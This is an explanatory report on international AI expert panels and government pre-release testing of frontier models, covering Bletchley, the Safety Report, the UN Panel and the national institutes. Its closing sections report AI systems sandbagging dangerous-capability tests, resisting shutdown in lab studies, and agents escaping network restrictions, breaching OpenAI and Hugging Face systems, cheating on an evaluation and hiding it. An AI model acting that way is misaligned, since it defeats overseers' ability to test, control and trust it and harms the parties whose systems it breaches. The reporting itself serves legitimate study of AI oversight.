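# International Expert Panels and Government Access to Frontier AI Models Before Release

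## What are these two instruments, and where did they come from?

Since 2023, states have tried to learn what the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do through international expert panels and government access to unreleased models. On an expert panel, scientists from many countries assess the published research and report on it to governments. Under an access arrangement, a company lets a state body examine a new model before the public can use it. The United Kingdom proposed both at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, for much the same reason: the companies that build these models know far more about them than governments do.

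### What governments could not see

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of its testing body, described "large insight gaps" between industry, governments, academia and the public. Few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems at the time. Most of that work took place inside the leading companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Companies also had no clear channel for sharing their findings with governments. Ministers argued for testing by the state in particular because evaluations that bear on national security may need very sensitive knowledge, which private testers do not have.

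Governments were also short of people who could do the work. Ian Hogarth, chair of the new UK AI Safety Institute, recalled in an institute progress report that the science and technology department had only one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. The UK described itself as the world's largest public funder of AI safety that year. If that was right, few other states could probably have tested such a model themselves.

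A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. The states at Bletchley used a slightly wider definition in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as a model built only for biology.

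An *expert panel* is a group of scientists whom governments appoint to assess the evidence on AI. It has no power to make rules. *Pre-release access* is permission for an outside tester to examine a model before the developer offers it to the public. A *government tester* is a state body that evaluates frontier models.

Testers examine both what a model can do and its *safeguards*, the training, filters and account checks that stop it from giving dangerous help. Safeguards are less effective in an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, because a skilled user can remove them with further training. The developer also cannot recall such a model, so a warning after release comes too late to stop people from obtaining it.

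Computer hacking shows how the two instruments differ. Suppose a developer plans to release a new model next month. An expert panel can review published studies and report how quickly AI systems in general are getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and how far researchers agree. It can't report on the new model, because nobody has published anything about it. A government tester with access can have the model attack a simulated network, count the steps it completes, and tell the developer and government ministers the results before the release.

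However, the tester learns about only one model at one date and may have to keep much of what it learns confidential, in which case other governments have to take its word. The tester also needs the company's permission, unlike a panel that reads published papers.

### The announcement of June 2023

The access arrangement came first, and it began with a speech. In April 2023 the UK had set up a small expert team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Infosecurity Magazine identified as the forerunner of the later institute. On 12 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened London Tech Week, an industry conference. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He also announced £100 million for the taskforce and a global summit on AI safety later that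 year.

The wording was ambiguous. "Early access" suggests a model that the public does not yet have, while "priority access" could mean only getting a product already on sale ahead of other customers. Sunak did not name the models or say how long before release the testers would get them, or whether they could examine a model with its safeguards switched off. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) said it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share.

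The pledge also did not pass automatically to the institute that replaced the taskforce. In its November founding paper, the UK government noted that the companies had promised the taskforce priority access, and wrote that it "will seek" the same for the institute. It wanted access that would allow "unhindered safety evaluations", with freedom to share the results as appropriate. Five months after the speech, the terms still depended on the companies' goodwill.

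### The Bletchley Declaration and the commission for a report

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The declaration imposes no legal duties, and UKTN (2023) called it more of a symbolic first step than a roadmap.

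The Declaration set a two-part agenda. The signatories would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would make policies suited to its own circumstances, including tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government. The second day produced one document for each part.

The scientific document was commissioned through the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), in which the summit's chair announced that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would lead a group of academics in writing a report on frontier AI. The countries represented at Bletchley would support the report. They are listed here with Mexico, which is not on the Declaration's list. Representatives of states would sit on a separate advisory panel, and the UK would supply the secretariat.

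In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that the idea was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, through which governments obtain an agreed account of climate science.

The commission was deliberately narrow. Bengio's group was to summarise the best existing research and identify where more was needed, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. A government could therefore back the report without committing itself to any rule that might follow. That probably helped persuade rival governments to support the same report, although none of them gave it as a reason. The limit also meant that the group had no right of access to companies' unreleased models, so if a developer had published nothing about a model, the group had little to summarise.

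According to the UK government, an interim version was presented at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the first full edition in Paris in February 2025. The series is now called the International AI Safety Report, or the Safety Report for short.

### The testing statement

The other document dealt with access. Far fewer governments backed it. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair listed ten countries and the European Union: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. Beside them stood ten names from industry: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. (Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so the ten names stand for nine corporate groups.)

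That day, Sunak called the result a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would test new models together before release. He added in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that the public should not rely on developers to "mark their own homework".

The text itself is much more cautious. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and agreed that testers should examine models both before and after deployment, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. But the governments only "plan", "depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing. They see a growing role for themselves in ensuring outside evaluations of models developed within their own countries and under their own laws. They would share results with other countries where a model will be available, if they can do so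 "safely, securely and appropriately".

Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* described the deal as legally non-binding, and the deal's wording supports that. No passage requires a company to hand over a model. The text also doesn't specify how long before release a test should start, or what should happen if a tester finds something alarming.

People at the summit disagreed about whether that mattered. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the UK's own press release that "voluntary commitments are good but will not be meaningful without more accountability." Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, took nearly the opposite view. As Rappler reported, he told journalists that "you've got to start with insight before you do oversight", and two people at the meeting said he had urged governments not to rush into legislation.

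Musk's point has some force for 2023, when the UK had barely begun to hire testers and could hardly have written a sound legal standard for a test it did not yet know how to run. But it gives no reason to leave access voluntary once the testers exist. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that nobody can test a complex algorithm exhaustively, and that developers must above all act fast when problems occur, before or after a model reaches the market. Even a strong legal right of access would not make exhaustive testing possible. Companies made more detailed promises in Seoul in 2024, again without a law behind them.

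China signed the Bletchley Declaration and is listed among the countries behind the scientific report, but it did not back the testing statement. The reason is less clear. Rappler reported that China was absent on the second day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that China's science ministry said otherwise a day after the summit closed. According to the ministry, its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, attended the second day's ministerial meeting, though he was missing from the public events and the group photograph. The ministry declined to explain why China had not agreed to the testing proposal.

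The UK's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had told Bloomberg TV on the first day that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. His remark is consistent with a British decision to exclude China, but Chinese reluctance would explain the missing name equally well, and neither government has publicly confirmed the reason.

Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Declaration at Bletchley, 18 do not appear on the testing statement, including China, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Nearly every state at the summit therefore backed the scientific report at the start, while only about a third, mostly rich allies of the United States, backed the testing plan.

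### The two institutes and their names

Both leading sponsors of the testing plan set up a government testing body in the same week. On 1 November 2023 the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

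Sunak had announced the British counterpart, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), on 26 October, and the government created it from its taskforce on 2 November. The government promised to fund it at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided the need remained. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that the mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

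The government did not make UK AISI a regulator. Its staff do not certify systems as safe and are not responsible for decisions to release them. Under the founding paper's definition, an evaluation is neither a pass/fail test nor a condition of release. The early tests were to cover how systems might help people who want to do harm, their effects on society, the strength of their safeguards, and abilities that might let them escape human control. By 5 February 2024, the institute had reported taking on 23 researchers and starting to test advanced systems before deployment.

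Both bodies changed their names in 2025. On 14 February, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in a new UK government, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute, keeping its abbreviation. His department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also introduced a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office.

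The institute's remit became narrower, at least on paper. The 2023 plan had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to test, but the announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start.

The American change carried a sharper political message. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained, in remarks that CIO Dive quoted, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), gave CAISI the job of evaluating the capabilities of AI systems and finding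 vulnerabilities in American and foreign ones. CAISI stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems.

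## How have expert panels on AI been designed?

Most people who propose an expert panel on AI start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as Sunak did at Bletchley. The IPCC's authors assess existing climate science rather than doing new research, and its member governments then negotiate the wording of the summary with them, line by line. The founders of the two existing AI panels kept the assessment of existing research but left out the negotiation with governments.

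### How the IPCC produces a report

Governments take part from the beginning. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), experts meet to draft an outline, and the member governments then decide whether to produce a report and, if so, its scope, schedule and budget. *Governmental Approval*, by Kari De Pryck, draws partly on IPCC sessions she watched between 2014 and 2022. She reports that delegates have sometimes opposed even the term "fossil fuel", because oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

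Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The IPCC's elected officers choose from these lists and may add other experts known for their publications. They aim for a range of views and regions, with at least one author from a developing country in each team and normally two or more. The authors work mainly from peer-reviewed literature. Where competing scientific views have significant support, the authors must set them out. They also use standard terms for how certain a finding is.

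Two rounds of review follow. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to review the first draft, with a minimum of six. Governments and experts then get at least eight weeks to review the second. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses.

In the last stage, government delegates and authors meet, usually for a week, and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The IPCC calls this *approval*. According to De Pryck, it gives states a degree of control that few other international institutions allow. The authors take part so that any change to the summary stays consistent with the underlying chapters, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). The chapters themselves receive only *acceptance*, which means that governments consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated their wording. A third procedure, *adoption*, goes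 section by section and applies to the longer part of a synthesis report.

If a few delegations object to a sentence, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many object, the chair sets up a formal contact group led by one government delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails too, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or the governments can agree to delete the sentence. Governments can't easily impose a change on the authors. De Pryck cites the philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 synthesis report and recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates reached agreement the next day.

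### What government approval gains and costs

Governments find it hard to disown a report they have approved. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had approved the latest assessment "and therefore have full ownership of its contents". A delegate who has accepted a sentence in the summary is not supposed to dispute it later in climate negotiations. De Pryck considers this one of the main reasons for the IPCC's standing among policymakers. She also finds that most government comments make the summary clearer. The UN's biodiversity panel has adopted a similar approval procedure.

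A government can still back away from a report it has approved. Critics can cite the approval against it, but approval does not commit it to act. The United States approved the summary of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming but stated for the record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. It then joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia at the UN climate talks in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

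One drawback of government approval is its effect on the wording. When governments reviewed the summary of the volume on cutting emissions in the IPCC's fifth assessment, several objected to a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Both had implications for the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained afterwards that they had ended up with a summary *by* policymakers instead of one for them. De Pryck also describes authors censoring themselves in advance to avoid what they expect a government to find unacceptable.

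The IPCC process is also slow. The two main review rounds alone take at least 14 weeks. The IPCC published its fourth assessment in 2007 and the synthesis of its fifth in 2014. Even the timetable requires consensus among governments. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that they had again failed to agree on one for the current set of reports and had settled for a measure that let work continue through 2026.

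### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Some researchers doubted early on that this model would suit AI. In July 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, including a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body of experts that would try to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks. They were not confident that the commission would work. There was little research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas a recent IPCC assessment had drawn on 14,000 papers and the work of 234 scientists from 66 states. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, political interests could also influence the work, because there would be no robust discipline like climate science to protect it.

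"International Institutions for Advanced AI" concluded that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build a scientific consensus. It added that the speed of AI progress might call for advisory panels with less formal structure and less political authority. Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's co-authors, agreed four months later to lead a similar panel.

Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, were more optimistic. Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, they proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Its seven signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive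 of Anthropic.

The proposed panel would deal only with safety and security. It would regularly evaluate what AI systems could do, what risks they posed and when they might reach further milestones, but it would have no power to regulate. Companies would report to it voluntarily, and it would protect their intellectual property so that they felt able to share details. If companies refused full access, the panel would rely on public information.

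Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that computer scientists and researchers would run the panel, not political appointees or diplomats, and that it would work "in the same way" as the IPCC. The comparison is only partly accurate, because diplomats share control of the IPCC's summaries, which gives governments ownership of the result. The proposed panel has the independence Suleyman and Schmidt admired in the IPCC, but it lacks this procedure. Two of the seven signatories also ran companies whose models the panel would assess, which makes rules on conflicts of interest essential. The published summary contains only a general principle that the analysis should be free of commercial bias.

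*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, objected that most countries had no part in the discussion of AI. It examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The report recommended a panel of experts from many disciplines who would serve as individuals, without pay. The panel would publish an annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on how AI could help development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. Its subjects would range from health care and farming to jobs. The report cited the IPCC and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation as models.

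Also in 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, jointly argued that more than one body should assess AI's risks. The other proposals help to explain the appeal of that idea. A panel serving all states needs members from every region and a wide range of subjects, while a panel on frontier models needs specialists and the trust of a few companies, and it would be hard to choose one set of members who could do both jobs well.

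### The two panels that exist

States did end up with two expert panels. In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that committed them to creating a scientific panel. The UN General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel is called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or the UN Panel for short.

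Under the resolution, the UN Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. More than 2,600 candidates were considered for the first term, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly voted to appoint the members in February 2026. Minkara, writing for the UN's Washington information centre, notes that they come from academia, companies, civil society, government and international organisations. UN employees can't serve.

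Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The resolution requires only disclosure, so working at an AI company or holding its shares does not disqualify anyone.

The Panel covers only the non-military domain, a limit that negotiators tightened during drafting. In the June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" appeared only in a description of the Global Digital Compact. By 17 July, negotiators had a draft that applied it to the Panel's own activities, and the final resolution kept that change. The limit will be hard to apply in practice, since a model that can break into a hospital's network can probably also break into an army's.

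The Safety Report has a much lighter structure. Under the UK government's published principles, Bengio, as chair, appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, whose names are public. Governments take part through a separate Expert Advisory Panel, which advises him on the content. The UK government said the principles were inspired by the practice of bodies like the IPCC, but it left out line-by-line approval.

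In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* listed advisory panel seats for 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Not all nominees hold public office. Canada chose its chief science adviser, Brazil chose a professor of computer science, and Australia's seat was vacant. Members agree to promote the findings in their own countries.

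| | UN Panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The UK chose the chair; the chair chooses the writers and senior advisers; governments and three international organisations nominate the advisory panel |
| Size | 40 members, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation | As many writers as the chair appoints; 33 seats on the advisory panel in July 2025 |
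| Term | Three years, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 | The chair appoints writers for each report |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, outside the military | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates and members disclose their interests | Public list of contributors; principles of objectivity and transparency |
| Frequency | One report a year, with thematic briefs as needed | Interim version in May 2024; full editions in January 2025 and in 2026 |
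| Role of governments | Appoint the members and hear up to two updates a year; no vote on the text | Nominate advisers, who comment on the content |
| Right to see unreleased models | None | None |

The two bodies are connected. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa issued the message that accompanied the UN Panel's first report. The Safety Report also has close ties to the government testers. The UK government explained in 2025 that the report's secretariat is housed in UK AISI until the participating countries agree on a long-term home. This arrangement does not give the report's writers a right to see the agency's confidential results.

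### Independence or government ownership

Governments do not approve the wording of either panel's reports, so they cannot delete a finding before publication. But the panels also lack the IPCC's main political advantage, since a government that dislikes a finding can truthfully say that it never agreed to it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested a compromise in its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* while states were still negotiating the UN resolution. An expert committee would write the annual report, and a separate advisory council would review it. The council could amend the text only if two-thirds of its members agreed to each change, and members who disagreed could add footnotes. If the council could not reach consensus on the whole report, two-thirds of its members could approve it.

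Majority voting would stop one state from blocking a report, but it might also let a large bloc rewrite a finding that the experts still believed. IPCC authors have some protection from this, since changing their text without their consent would bring the IPCC severe criticism. An AI panel with majority voting would need equivalent protection, such as a right for the experts to reject an amendment that contradicts the evidence.

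States left an advisory council out of the final resolution, but they can still influence the UN Panel in ways other than choosing its members. The resolution provides for staff support "within existing resources" and invites voluntary donations, which donors must make public. Suleyman and colleagues had asked for stable funding so that their panel could be fully independent, and the UN Panel does not have it. The Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel's mandate during a review of the Global Digital Compact scheduled for 2027, well before the members' terms end. The Panel may therefore hesitate to offend the states that will decide its future, even though they cannot change its text.

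The Safety Report depends on fewer governments, and most of all on the British government. This makes it easier to run, but a change in British policy could damage it more than a change in any other country's policy.

Leaving out government approval was probably right for AI. The American statement of 2018 shows that approval would not have guaranteed governments' support for the findings, and the IPCC's timetable shows how much delay it can cause. Without it, though, governments might ignore a report in which they have no stake. The Safety Report's advisory panel partly addresses this by giving national experts a say in the text but no veto.

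### Breadth or depth

The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, including the science of AI, economics, human rights, child safety and security. If the 40 members were split equally among these areas, each would have fewer than six people. The shortage is smaller than this suggests, because the panel can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Still, covering so many areas leaves the panel less time for any one question, such as how well safeguards resist attack.

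The nationality rule adds to the difficulty because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and those two countries together can hold at most four of the 40 seats. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that wide representation makes a panel more legitimate but can make it harder to gather the people who work at the technical frontier and get them to agree.

The UN advisers had a good answer, at least for a body that claims to inform every state. A government in one of the 118 excluded countries has little reason to trust an assessment that experts from a few rich countries wrote for their own ministers. It may also care more about schools or jobs than about a model that can design a virus. The narrower Safety Report can concentrate on advanced AI because another body now covers the rest. This is a good argument for having more than one body, provided the two do not review the same studies.

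### Is climate science the wrong model?

The most common complaint about an "IPCC for AI" is that AI changes much faster than climate science, which has decades of measurements and a large, settled literature. A study of an AI model can be out of date before the first draft of an assessment is finished. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group in Washington, rejects the idea altogether and calls the IPCC's own reports "supposedly authoritative".

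Defenders of expert panels can reply that much of the IPCC's delay comes from its procedure, which an AI panel need not copy. The record so far supports them. Bengio's group had an interim report ready about six months after the UK commissioned it. The UN Panel's members took up their posts on 12 February 2026, met in person for the first time in Madrid that April, and published their first report on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva a few days later. The Panel had less than five months to write that report and labelled it preliminary, so working quickly may have reduced its depth.

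A panel can also publish shorter documents between its main reports. The UN advisers wanted quarterly digests. The Oxford Martin group proposed reports every six months, with drafts made public as soon as the experts in a working group had approved them. The final UN resolution provides for only one summary report a year, including thematic briefs where the Panel thinks them necessary. The Panel has said it will use these briefs for fast-moving issues.

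Even the IPCC has a quicker kind of publication, the *technical paper*. Experts and governments review a draft at the same time for at least four weeks, and governments then review it again for at least four more. No session has to approve the result, and a government's unresolved objection can go in a footnote. But the authors may use only material from earlier IPCC reports and the studies those reports relied on. An AI panel that borrowed this procedure would have to drop that restriction to include new material in its papers.

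*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the main academic conferences on machine learning, should organise scientific agreement on specific topics so that policymakers can choose measures that are feasible and backed by research. It acknowledges a weakness in this plan: experts disagree most about extreme risks, the subject on which governments most want advice. A panel that insisted on one shared view of those risks would either say very little or hide the dispute. IPCC authors must already describe competing views that have serious support, and an AI panel can do the same. A clear account of what experts disagree about, and which evidence would settle it, is more useful to a minister than a vague statement they can all sign.

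These replies deal fairly well with speed, but less well with the ownership of evidence. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without permission, but researchers need the developer's permission to study an AI model before its release. IPCC authors may use unpublished material if they can justify it and reviewers can see it. A developer might not let reviewers see material on an unreleased model, because they come from many countries and some may work for competitors. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted panel would persuade companies to share more than the law required. Neither of the panels that governments created has an agreed channel for companies to do this.

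## What have the panels reported, and who has used it?

The Safety Report came out in an interim version in 2024 and a first full edition in January 2025, followed by shorter key updates late in 2025 and a second full edition in February 2026. The UN Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and a brief on a single incident that September. The Panel drew on the Safety Report at several points, so the two bodies are less independent of each other than they look.

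### The Safety Report in 2026

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the current evidence on the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan. According to Bengio and colleagues, the experts had full discretion over the content.

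The arrival of AI agents was a notable change from the 2025 edition. These systems plan and act towards a goal by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. At a session with digital ministers on 20 February, the moderator asked Bengio what was new, and he pointed to the rapid rise of agents that can operate for extended periods (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026).

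The UN Panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) repeats several of the Safety Report's conclusions. It cites Bengio's group for the judgement that capabilities are still advancing in key domains. The causes are new training techniques and *inference-time compute*, the computation a model spends working out an answer. Several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, much earlier than many experts had predicted. The Panel also cites the Safety Report on evaluation. AI models do not go through the rigorous independent testing that drugs and aircraft do, so assurance of their safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

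Both bodies use the term *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts before the evidence is clear may restrict something harmless or miss the real danger. If it waits for proof, the harm may already have happened, because research on AI takes longer than developing new models.

Whether it is worse for a government to act too early or too late depends partly on whether the mistake can be undone. A government can repeal an unnecessary rule, although companies will already have borne some cost from following it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so the case for acting early is much stronger for dangerous open-weight models than for, say, a chatbot that its developer can switch off.

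### The UN Panel's preliminary report

The UN Panel had less time and a much wider subject. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the launch, its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half and that its figures ran only to May.

The seven domains are AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and governance. Many of the findings concern everyday uses of AI. In one trial described by the UN Panel, nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics with or without AI. Students with a standard chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, and students with an AI tutor designed to give guided hints did 127% better. But the students who had relied on the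 standard chatbot underperformed in a later assessment. The Panel also reported that machine translation for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The Panel could not reach a clear conclusion on jobs. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel took the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, so the two results may not be comparable.

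The evidence on capabilities was more consistent. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. One study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, the Panel expects that agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. At the launch, Bengio said nobody knows whether the trend will continue. He saw no evidence of a plateau but said companies could still "hit a wall" the following month.

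The Panel warned that high scores can mislead because a model may have memorised the answers during training. Many tests have also become too easy to separate a very capable model from a better one. Some models may recognise that they are being tested, and some are capable of deception. Such a model could deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, whether or not a person had instructed it to. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

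### Who has the computers, and who can check the models

According to the UN Panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 from China and 13 from all other countries. Private companies developed 91% of notable models.

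The 75% is a share of the 500 largest known clusters, which leaves out secret facilities and many smaller ones. A reporter at the launch turned the figures into a claim that the two countries control about 90% of *global* AI computing power. The Panel is partly to blame, because a caption in its report describes the United States as hosting close to 75% of global capacity. The general finding probably still holds, since only large clusters can train a frontier model.

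The Panel's most important finding for government testing is that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models and depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. Its evidence for this is weaker than its evidence on computing power. For expertise in advanced economies, it relies mainly on a 2024 journal article, which argued that most of their governments lack the technical staff to understand rapid change. The finding is still plausible, given how few states had such staff in 2023. But a minister could learn little from it about which countries could build a testing team quickly, or what that would cost.

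The Panel suggested that national and regional AI safety institutes might help, as might temporarily posting technical staff to regulators. It also noted that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. A country that relied only on American or British tests could therefore miss failures that affect its own citizens.

### How 40 people agreed

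Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that 40 scientists from different backgrounds move towards the centre when they have to agree, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. By her account, everything in the report went through that process and is "the minimum we all agree on".

The UN Panel's own disclaimer is more modest, describing a "broad consensus" and stating that no member is expected to endorse every point. Ressa's two descriptions are also not quite consistent. If members negotiate a text towards the centre, they may leave out the most reassuring claims as well as the most alarming ones, so a reader cannot assume that the real danger is greater than the Panel reported.

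The Panel was more explicit about what it did not know. It listed subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions, including the economy-wide effect of AI on productivity and the risk that people outside governments will use AI to make biological weapons. It found that AI was lowering the level of expertise needed to make these weapons, but that the extent of the risk was poorly understood. Such a list is more useful than a single compromise estimate because governments can use it to decide which research to fund.

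The Panel makes no formal recommendations. When an Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not called for an international body to examine models before release, Bengio replied that the Panel's role was to supply evidence and that recommendations would make the work "very politicized". He cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as a warning. Ressa thought that leaving out recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

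The text itself does not separate evidence from advice so clearly. The Panel wrote that agentic AI "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a UN platform was "one promising option" for talks between developers, states and scientists. Most readers could guess which policies its members prefer. But a government can accept the evidence that outsiders cannot verify developers' tests and still reject a UN platform.

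### Loss of control

The July report and the September brief both discuss *loss of control*, which the UN Panel defined in the brief as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The evidence changed considerably between the two documents.

In July, the Panel relied mainly on laboratory studies in which AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It found no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and the Panel cited "some forecasters" who think better AI could therefore speed up the development of still better AI, which people would find harder to control.

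The UN Panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, summarizes a real incident in which OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026. The agents then broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

The Panel considered two explanations. The simpler one, which it called the default interpretation, is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's list of failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The more serious explanation is that current training can lead agents to adopt unwanted goals of their own, in this case cheating on an evaluation, and to knowingly break safety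 rules and hide what they have done.

The difference matters because the two problems need different remedies. Greater competence usually reduces random mistakes, but, as the brief explains, better planning can make a system's behaviour worse if it is pursuing the wrong goal. A developer that only repaired its network would still have an agent inclined to cheat, and the next agent might find another way out.

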